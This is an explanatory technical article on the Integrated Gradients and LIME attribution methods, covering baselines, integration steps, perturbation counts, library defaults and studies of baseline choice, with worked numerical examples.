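# Integrated Gradients and LIME: how baselines, integration steps and perturbation counts shape their explanations

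## How Integrated Gradients and LIME explain a single prediction

Integrated Gradients and LIME are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Each method scores every part of the input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a table row, for its contribution to the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks. Free software libraries let users run either method with a few lines of code.

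Both methods leave several decisions to the user or to whoever set the library's defaults. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a reference input, which someone has to choose. LIME tests altered copies of the input, so someone has to decide how to alter it, how many copies to make and how much weight to give the distant ones. Two people who choose differently can get different scores for the same prediction by the same model. More computation removes the difference when it comes from numerical error, but not when their choices amount to asking different questions.

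### Attribution and the gradient

Both methods produce post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's predictions without changing the model. An attribution is the score for one feature in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they use to mean the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify the behaviour of the model as a whole from its structure alone. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. For example, a high score for income in a loan decision describes how the model's output depends on the income figure, relative to some reference. A real rise in the applicant's income would probably change other entries on the form too, and the score does not account for those changes.

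Even with that limit, attributions can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

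A linear model is the easiest to explain this way because its output is a weighted sum of its features. If the model multiplies feature $x_i$ by a coefficient $w_i$, that feature's contribution is the product $w_i x_i$, and people who debug linear models routinely inspect these products. A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which contains one partial derivative, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, for each feature. This is the rate at which the output $F$ changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Multiplying each partial derivative by the feature's value gives a quick attribution, since a deep-learning library can compute the whole gradient in one pass.

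It can also be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. When $x$ is below 1, $1 - x$ is positive and the formula reduces to $f(x) = x$, which has a slope of 1. When $x$ is 1 or more, ReLU returns zero and $f$ stays flat at 1.

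At $x = 2$ the output is 1, up from 0 at $x = 0$. Since $x$ is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 0. The gradient correctly describes small changes, since moving $x$ from 2 to 2.1 leaves the output at 1, but it doesn't reflect the earlier rise between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

This flattening is usually called saturation, and it is common in classifiers. Once a network gives a class a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that probability is often close to zero, even for the features that make the probability so high. Sundararajan and colleagues address this problem with a requirement they call Sensitivity(a). If an input and a reference input differ in one feature, and the model's predictions for them differ, then that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient does not meet this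 requirement, and in their image examples it tends to put weight on irrelevant pixels.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by computing the gradient at many points instead of one. The user first picks a baseline, written $x'$, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of features. For vision models Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. For text models they suggest a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. (Whether zero really amounts to absence is a problem of its own.) The method then follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by how far each feature has moved:

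$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along a straight line from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. With a black image as the baseline, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the same photograph with its pixel values halved. The fraction is the partial derivative for feature $i$ at each point on the line. Because $\alpha$ covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of these derivatives. The factor in front, $x_i - x'_i$, is the difference between the feature's value in the input and its value in the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both gets a score of zero, however much it affects the model's output.

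For the saturated function, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 while $\alpha$ is below $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because the point is still below 1, and 0 after that. The average gradient along the line is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Multiplying it by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, so $x$ gets credit for the full rise. Potts compared gradient times input with Integrated Gradients on a saturated one-variable model, using Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch deep-learning framework. Gradient times input gave 0 and Integrated Gradients gave 1.

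That the answer equals the change in output is no accident of the example. Integrated Gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In Integrated Gradients, the attributions of all $n$ features add up to the output of the model $F$ at the input minus its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path from the baseline to the input. It holds if $F$ is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, as networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers are. Completeness guarantees Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution equals the entire change in output.

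When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the prediction itself, so each can be read as a share of it. Sundararajan and colleagues calculated such shares for a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

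However, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. If the output rises by 0.8 between baseline and input, attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 satisfy it, and so do 0.7 and 0.1. The split depends on the path from baseline to input, so a curved path would generally give a different split from a straight one. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, justifies the straight path with a further argument about symmetry between features.

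In practice software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum uses $m$ integration steps, each of which requires one gradient computation. Because the sum only approximates the integral, the computed attributions usually don't add up exactly to the total required by completeness. The difference is the completeness gap. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check this gap and to increase $m$ if it is too large.

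For text, the attribution of a word is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as one would hope. It also showed that the network used the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions, a spurious association like the one with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

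### LIME

LIME needs no gradients. It queries the model on altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and fits a much simpler model to them. This simple model is the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues set out a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. Choose interpretable features, which are units that a person can recognise and which may differ from the numbers that go into the model. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, patches of adjacent, similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which features are present, and the original input is a list of ones.
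2. Draw perturbed samples. For each sample LIME picks at random how many features to keep and which ones. A word that it drops disappears from the text, and a superpixel that it drops turns grey. The number of samples is the perturbation count, $N$.
3. Query the model on every altered copy $z$ and record the output $f(z)$. For a classifier this is normally the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.
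4. Weight each sample by its proximity to the original input, so that copies with little missing count for more.
5. Select at most $K$ features, to keep the explanation short enough to read. The original version does this with Lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak features to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear surrogate model to the selected features by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients.

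The weights in the fourth step come from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the original input and the altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues give cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images as examples. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance zero has weight 1, one at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02 and hardly matters.

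The surrogate $g$ is the linear model with the smallest weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The objective in the LIME paper has two terms. The first is the sum, over all samples, of the squared difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the sample's weight. The second penalizes complexity and becomes infinite if the surrogate has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Minimizing this objective exactly is impractical, so LIME first selects features and then fits the surrogate. The paper's surrogate, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, has no constant, but the LIME package, written by the method's inventors, also fits an intercept and returns it with the coefficients.

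Because the samples are random, a second run gives somewhat different coefficients. LIME can also be slow, since the model has to process every altered copy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees with $N = 5{,}000$, and around ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Newer hardware may change these timings, but the running time still grows in proportion to $N$.

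Such a surrogate has two limits, both described in the LIME paper. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent superpixels cannot explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a linear surrogate may fit poorly. Users can check the fit with the $R^2$ score the package returns, which measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces.

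### LIME on two words, by hand

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the whole review is "great fun". Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the text, so random sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for both words, 0.5 for "great" alone, 0.3 for "fun" alone and 0.1 for an empty text, and all four versions have equal weight.

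With equal weights and every combination present once, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

- for "great", (0.9 + 0.5)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5
- for "fun", (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

The intercept has to make the surrogate's average equal the model's average, which is 0.45. Each word is present in half of the versions, so the intercept is 0.45 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.05. The surrogate is then $g = 0.05 + 0.5\,z'_1 + 0.3\,z'_2$, and its fit looks like this:

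| Text | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great fun | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| great | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| fun | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every fitted value is off by 0.05, and no other linear fit has a smaller overall error. The errors arise because the words interact. "Great" adds 0.6 when "fun" is present (0.9 against 0.3) but only 0.4 without it (0.5 against 0.1). A linear surrogate can give each word only one weight, so it gives "great" the average, 0.5. The fit is excellent by the usual measure, with an $R^2$ of about 0.97, so a user who looked only at that score would have little reason to suspect an interaction.

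Proximity weights change LIME's coefficients, even though the model stays the same. If the full review has a weight of 1, each one-word version ½ and the empty text ¼, the coefficients become 0.53 and 0.33. This moves them closer to 0.6 and 0.4, the effects of deleting each word from the full review.

Users often estimate the effect of removing words by subtracting their LIME coefficients from the model's predicted probability. A blog post in the LIME package's repository does this for a newsgroup classifier that gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both words should bring the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This estimate comes from the surrogate and is rough wherever features interact. In the two-word example with equal weights, subtraction gives the model's exact output when both words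 are removed (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1), but when only "fun" is removed, it gives 0.6 while the model outputs 0.5.

### What each method needs and what its scores mean

Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients, and those gradients must be informative. This rules out random forests, because their output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists and the completeness theorem does not apply. LIME needs only a function that takes an input and returns an output, so it works on random forests and on models that can be reached only through someone else's interface, provided the user can make enough queries.

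The scores also differ in meaning. An Integrated Gradients attribution is a share of $F(x) - F(x')$. A LIME coefficient is the change in the surrogate's output when a feature goes from absent to present, so it is an average effect over the samples. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total. With equal weights, the two words' coefficients happened to sum to 0.8, which equals the difference between the model's outputs for the full and the empty text, but with the unequal weights they summed to about 0.87.

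On a linear model, the two methods give nearly the same scores. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns exactly the coefficient times the feature's value. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that when a linear model takes in TF-IDF values, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. TF-IDF counts how often a word occurs in a document and discounts words that are common everywhere. The proof covers the LIME package's default text settings without feature selection. A serious disagreement between the methods on such a model would therefore point to a setting or a bug, while on other models it has more to do with nonlinearity.

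The two-word review shows how nonlinearity separates them. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be dials that turn each word's embedding up from zero to full strength, and suppose that zero strength has the same effect as deleting the word. The simplest function that passes through all four outputs is

$$F(z_1, z_2) = 0.1 + 0.4\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_1 z_2$$

Both dials equal $\alpha$ along the straight line from an empty text to the full review. The partial derivatives there are $0.4 + 0.2\alpha$ and $0.2 + 0.2\alpha$, which average 0.5 and 0.3 over the line, the same values as LIME's.

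Adding $0.6\,z_1(1 - z_1)z_2$ to the function leaves LIME's coefficients at 0.5 and 0.3, because the term is zero for all four versions of the text. But it changes the gradients along the line, so Integrated Gradients now gives each word 0.4. Adding $0.1(z_1 - z_2)^3$ to the original function instead changes only LIME's scores. The outputs for "great" alone and "fun" alone become 0.6 and 0.2, and so do LIME's coefficients. The new term and its gradient are both zero on the line, where $z_1 = z_2$, so Integrated Gradients stays at 0.5 and 0.3. The two methods can disagree because LIME's scores depend on what the model does when pieces of the text are missing, while those of Integrated Gradients depend on what it does with faded versions of the whole text, and a model can behave quite differently on the two.

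Sundararajan and colleagues accepted that fitting a local surrogate satisfies what they call implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical explanations. But they argued that it does not guarantee sensitivity, because all the samples might fall on a flat stretch of the function. How serious this problem is depends on how LIME alters the input. For the saturated function at $x = 2$, if removing the feature means setting it to 0, the two outputs are 1 and 0 and LIME's coefficient is 1, the right answer. If the samples are instead values of $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5, every output is 1 and the coefficient is 0, the same as the gradient. They also objected that a surrogate over individual pixels needs a very large number of samples. Superpixels reduce that number considerably but make the explanation coarser.

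Sarpong and Commey survey the whole family of methods and conclude that every one relies on assumptions. They say that Integrated Gradients' assumptions are in the choice of reference input and path, and LIME's are in the distribution of perturbed samples, which determines what counts as nearby.

### Settings and defaults

Many users never make these choices consciously because the software supplies defaults. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation page lists defaults of 50 integration steps and a baseline of zero. The library reports the completeness gap, labelled "convergence delta", only on request. It also uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the integration points unevenly for greater accuracy, whereas the original paper used an evenly spaced sum.

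By default, the lime package draws 5,000 perturbed samples for text and tables and 1,000 for images, while Captum's LIME implementation draws 25. The description beside Captum's code gives the default as 50, but the value in the code is 25. An example in the same file overrides the default and uses 200 samples for an input with 16 features.

Even LIME's kernel differs between the 2016 paper and later software. In Captum the exponent is $-d^2/(2w^2)$, where $d$ is the distance and $w$ the width, while the paper has no factor of 2. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the lime package's code for tables, takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which is equivalent to Captum's version. To reproduce a width $\sigma$ from the paper's formula in either program, a user has to enter about $0.71\,\sigma$.

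The lime package also drops Lasso from its default routine. It fits ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little without setting any to zero. It chooses features by adding them one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it keeps those with the largest products of coefficient and feature value.

| Setting | Original paper | Captum default | lime package default |
|---|---|---|---|
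| **Integrated Gradients** | | | |
| Baseline | Black image; zero embedding vector | Zero | Method not included |
| Path | Straight line | Straight line | – |
| Integration steps, m | 20 to 300; 100 to 1,000 for a translation network | 50 | – |
| Integration rule | Evenly spaced sum | Gauss–Legendre | – |
| Report of completeness gap | Check recommended | Off | – |
| **LIME** | | | |
| Replacement for a removed feature | Words: nothing; superpixels: grey | Zero | Words: nothing; tables: value drawn using training data; images: no fill colour specified |
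| Perturbation count, N | 5,000 in a timing example; 15,000 in simulated-user tests | 25 | Text and tables: 5,000; images: 1,000 |
| Distance | Text: cosine; images: Euclidean | Cosine | Text and images: cosine; tables: Euclidean |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−d²/2w²) | Tables: exp(−d²/2w²) |
| Kernel width | No fixed value; cross-validation in simulated-user tests | 1.0 | Text: 25; tables: 0.75 × √(number of columns); images: 0.25 |
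| Surrogate model | Lasso for selection, then least squares | Lasso with penalty 0.01 | Ridge regression |
| Maximum number of features, K | 10; 6 in one user study | No set limit | Text and tables: 10; images: 100,000 |

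## What a zero baseline means

Captum uses a baseline of zeros unless the user supplies another. The reasoning behind this choice goes back to Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients. They argue that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so an attribution needs a baseline input that represents the cause's absence. The model's score at the baseline should be near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the model's score for the actual input. The baseline should also carry no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. For object recognition, they say, a black image meets both conditions.

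Comparing a feature's presence with its absence is difficult in a network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) traces the difficulty to the game theory that inspired the method, in which a participant can be left out of a coalition. In a network's input, every pixel position must hold some colour and every column of a table some number, so some value has to stand for "missing", and that value may already mean something else.

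In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject a zero baseline for heart recordings because no physiological condition produces a trace in which every sample is zero. They use a resting trace instead, because cardiologists judge a trace against a resting one.

### The near-zero score

An all-zero input often scores near zero because of how networks compute their output. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. If every bias is zero and every such function maps zero to zero, an all-zero input scores exactly zero for every class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes this argument and adds that the output is often near zero even when the biases are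 not. It calls the choice of zero reasonable, "although arbitrary".

Sundararajan and colleagues also describe the prediction at a good baseline as neutral, which is different from requiring it to be near zero. A neutral classifier with 1,000 classes gives each a probability of 0.001, which is near zero, but a neutral classifier with two classes gives each 0.5. For a sentiment model, 0.5 is a sensible output for an empty review, but it doesn't meet the near-zero requirement. If the user explains the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability, the same output becomes 0 and meets the requirement.

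Passing the test doesn't single out a baseline either. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 3. Three baselines that score exactly zero give three different explanations:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The partial derivative for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the path, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The partial derivative for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 0.5, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 1.5. The full attribution of 3 goes to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes, and to $x_1$ if the baseline is (0, 3), because only $x_1$ changes.

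Every point with a zero coordinate passes the test, because the product is zero there. The baseline (2, 0), for example, gives −1.5 and 4.5, so the test doesn't settle even the sign of an attribution. All these figures are exact, so more integration steps would not change them, and they add up to 3, which leaves no completeness gap. The objection that only (0, 0) is truly empty assumes that zero means empty, which is the point in dispute.

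Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, go further and call the near-zero rule wrong. They work with DETR, a network that finds objects in a picture and returns a box and a class score for each. DETR returns boxes and scores even for a completely black image. For a box coordinate, zero is only the origin of the coordinate system, not a neutral value. They think the rule looked sound because the first applications were mostly classifiers, whose final step, the softmax, pushes the probabilities of weak classes towards zero. They would choose the baseline from the input alone and read the attributions as explaining $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the value of $F(x')$.

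That reading is always valid, since completeness holds for any baseline. A near-zero score only makes the attributions easier to read.

Sundararajan and colleagues require a baseline to contain no signal as well as score near zero. They give the example of a microscope photograph altered very slightly, in a carefully designed way, so that its score for "elephant" is zero. This image would pass the near-zero test, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant could contain traces of the microscope.

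This requirement rules out the microscope image but leaves several candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues say that random noise conveys the absence of objects just as a black image does, and they prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object to both because networks trained on photographs have rarely processed a uniformly black image or pure noise, so the explanation compares the input with an implausible outlier. They suspect that no fixed baseline can suit every input and also stay close to real data.

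### Features that equal their baseline value

With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels always have an attribution of zero. The factor is also small for pixels close to black, which reduces their attribution. In the Distill article, the attributions for a photograph that the Inception V4 network correctly labels "killer whale" leave out the black parts of the animal. Goh and colleagues found that zero-baseline maps for another network, DenseNet121, also mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

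The Distill article's other example is a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of 0.

A small invented model shows where the credit goes. Let the predicted risk be

$$F = 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s/70) + 0.002\,a$$

where $s$ is blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and $a$ is age in years. For a 50-year-old with a reading of 0, the risk is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. At the zero baseline it is already 0.8, since the baseline has the same fatal reading. Only 0.1 is left to explain, and all of it goes to age. If the baseline has a normal reading of 90 and everything else stays as it was, blood sugar receives 0.8 and age 0.1.

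The near-zero test would have helped here, because a risk of 0.8 at the baseline is a clear warning. But it can miss the problem with the whale. Sundararajan and colleagues report that black images generally score near zero in image models. If that holds for "killer whale", the baseline passes the test and the attributions add up as they should, but the black skin still gets no attribution. The test can therefore expose some bad baselines, but passing it is only weak evidence that a baseline is good.

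Defenders of the zero baseline reply that the method should behave this way. If the baseline stands for absence, a feature at its baseline value is absent and should get no credit. The Distill article acknowledges that this idea is central to the definition of a baseline. This reasoning works well where zero means that something is absent. In the chemistry network from the 2017 paper, for instance, the baseline has zeros in place of the features that describe each atom and pair of atoms, and it would be odd to credit an atom that the molecule doesn't contain.

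Treating a zero baseline as the absence of information fails when zero is itself evidence. The black pixels in a photo of a killer whale show its skin, so nothing is missing from them. The same problem can arise even when zero does mean absence. A bank's model may approve a loan because the applicant has zero missed payments, but a zero baseline gives that reason no credit.

Another constant baseline causes the same problem for a different color. With a white baseline, the method assigns zero attribution to white pixels, and with a blue one, to blue pixels. Blurred, random and data-based baselines are meant to avoid this, but they have problems of their own.

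### Zero after preprocessing

A zero in the model's input often differs from a zero in the raw data, such as a black pixel or a blood-sugar reading of 0, because software transforms the data before the model receives it. The most common transformation is standardisation, which subtracts each feature's average and divides the result by its standard deviation. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. After standardisation, black becomes −1.8, white becomes 2.2, and zero is the average brightness. An image of zeros is then a uniform picture in the average colour of the training data. If a user keeps Captum's default, that picture is the baseline, and pixels of the average colour get no credit.

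In the blood-sugar example, standardisation helps. Zero now stands for the average reading, so the fatal value gets a large attribution and an average reading gets none.

Published descriptions don't always make clear which baseline was used. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, uses a black image "in normalized pixel space" as its visual baseline. This could mean a black picture whose pixel values were then standardised, or an image whose standardised values are all zero, which would not look black. Readers would need to know which to reproduce the attributions.

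Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) build a general argument on this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They propose input invariance, the requirement that a change in how the data are encoded should not change the explanations if it does not change the model's predictions. To test it, they add a constant $m$ to every input and correct for the shift in the network's first layer by replacing the bias $b$ of each neuron $w \cdot x + b$ with $b - w \cdot m$. The two changes cancel, so the second network gives the same output for every shifted input as the first gives for the original.

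One input and one weight are enough to see the effect:

| | Original | Shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $f_1(x) = 2x$ | $f_2(x) = 2x - 6$ |
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution, baseline 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 2 × (4 − 0) = 8 |
| Attribution, baseline moved with the data | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 |

The outputs and gradients are identical, but the zero-baseline attribution rises from 2 to 8. Completeness holds in both cases, because $f_2(0) = -6$ and 2 − (−6) = 8, so the completeness gap would not reveal the change. Moving the baseline from 0 to 3, along with the data, restores the original attribution of 2.

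Kindermans and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Their attribution maps differed with a zero baseline but matched with a baseline filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, which is black in either encoding. The zero baseline gave different maps because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background, so with a white baseline, strokes at full brightness get no attribution.

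With a black baseline, the attributions stay the same under that shift because all pixels move by the same amount, but they change when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image and corrected the bias as before, the boxes appeared in the attributions under both the zero and the black baseline. They then used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, small enough that the digit remained visible, and the cat appeared in the digit's attributions.

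Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for any shift, including the checkered boxes and the cat, if the baseline moves by the same vector $m$ as the data. Every point on the path then moves by $m$ too, so the gradients there and the factor $x_i - x'_i$ are unchanged. The experiments therefore rule out only choosing the baseline as a number, such as zero or the smallest pixel value, without checking which image that number represents. The cat shift has to be constructed deliberately for a particular image, whereas changing the pixel range is a routine engineering decision.

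Cui and Fan object to the near-zero rule but keep the all-zero input because they think both people and models read pixel values from an implicit starting point of 0. The shift argument counts against this. There is no reason to expect a model trained on values from −1 to 0 to treat 0 as a starting point, and people looking at the picture never see the numbers.

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing attributions. This would cancel the shifts they studied, but they do not expect it to cover every transformation. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit but could easily miss a comparable distortion when explaining an audio or language model.

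### Zero in text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Normally no row is all zeros, so no sentence can produce an all-zero input. Using a zero baseline is also different from deleting the words, because a ten-token sentence becomes ten zero vectors that still occupy ten positions.

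Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero vector is not a valid text input but defend it on mathematical grounds. They say that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors (ones with a small norm). A vector of length zero is then the limiting case of unimportance.

This claim is about what training tends to do, and it may not hold for every architecture. The paper's text examples used a convolutional classifier and an older kind of translation network. Many current language models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer uses it, which largely cancels differences in length. In such a model, halving an embedding hardly changes what that layer receives, and most of the change happens very close to the zero baseline.

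Confusingly, "zero" can also refer to a token's number in the vocabulary. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses layer conductance, a relative of Integrated Gradients that scores a model's internal layers, and creates the reference text by replacing every token number with 0. Number 0 is an ordinary vocabulary entry with its own embedding, such as the exclamation mark in GPT-2.

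Researchers have tried several substitutes for the zero vector. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the token for unknown words and the mask token. Another is the padding token, which is added to shorter texts to make all texts the same length. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by guessing words that the mask token has replaced. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, recommends the mask token over padding. He argues that the padding token is untrained, so its embedding could happen to lie close to a real word and distort the explanation, while the mask token has replaced many different words in training and should be about equally close to each.

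His experiments support the recommendation. He ran Integrated Gradients with both baselines on three models, each trained to classify sentiment on three datasets. He measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the prediction falls when the 20% of words with the highest attributions are hidden. A higher score is better, and the mask baseline scored higher in all nine cases.

| Model | SST2 (mask / padding) | IMDB (mask / padding) | Rotten Tomatoes (mask / padding) |
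|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.445 / 0.251 | 0.534 / 0.186 | 0.341 / 0.208 |
| RoBERTa | 0.405 / 0.227 | 0.441 / 0.169 | 0.354 / 0.151 |
| BERT | 0.345 / 0.235 | 0.302 / 0.117 | 0.307 / 0.201 |

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) favours the mask for a different reason, which is that it brings the model's output close to zero. For a text of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with all masks and 1.12 with all padding. For a single token, it was 1.36 with a mask and 1.40 with padding, so neither brings the output close to zero on very short texts.

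A later comparison reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested zero, mask, padding and average embeddings on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action, using 4,735 tweets and sentences from four collections. The mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and on sufficiency, which checks whether the prediction holds when only the top-scoring words are kept. The other three did about equally well. The differences were small but statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero, mainly because the model's output for it was the lowest at nearly all text lengths. The mask did worst on both measures even though its integration was the most accurate, with the smallest relative completeness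 gap of the four.

Both papers include RoBERTa, so the type of model alone cannot explain the conflict. The number of steps probably doesn't explain it either. Enguehard used 50 steps and Aghababaei and colleagues used 300, but when Enguehard used 250 for BERT with the mask baseline, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. The tasks differ, and the tests may also remove words in different ways. A test could favour a baseline that resembles whatever it puts in place of the removed words. Until someone separates these causes, a ranking of baselines from one model and task is an unreliable guide to their ranking on another.

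Large language models that predict the next token usually have no mask token, so zero remains a common baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with the simpler gradient times input on six such models and two datasets. The test replaces the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measures how much the log-probability of the correct next token falls, so a more negative score is better. Integrated Gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five, and better in one. On Llama-3.2 3B, using passages whose last word depends on distant context, Integrated Gradients scored −0.69, gradient times input scored −1.12, and a random ranking scored −0.23.

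The test uses zero vectors, so it should suit a zero baseline. Liu and colleagues suggest that each method's faithfulness may depend on the model's architecture. Their main comparison includes only one version of Integrated Gradients, with 20 steps, so it cannot separate the effect of the baseline from numerical error.

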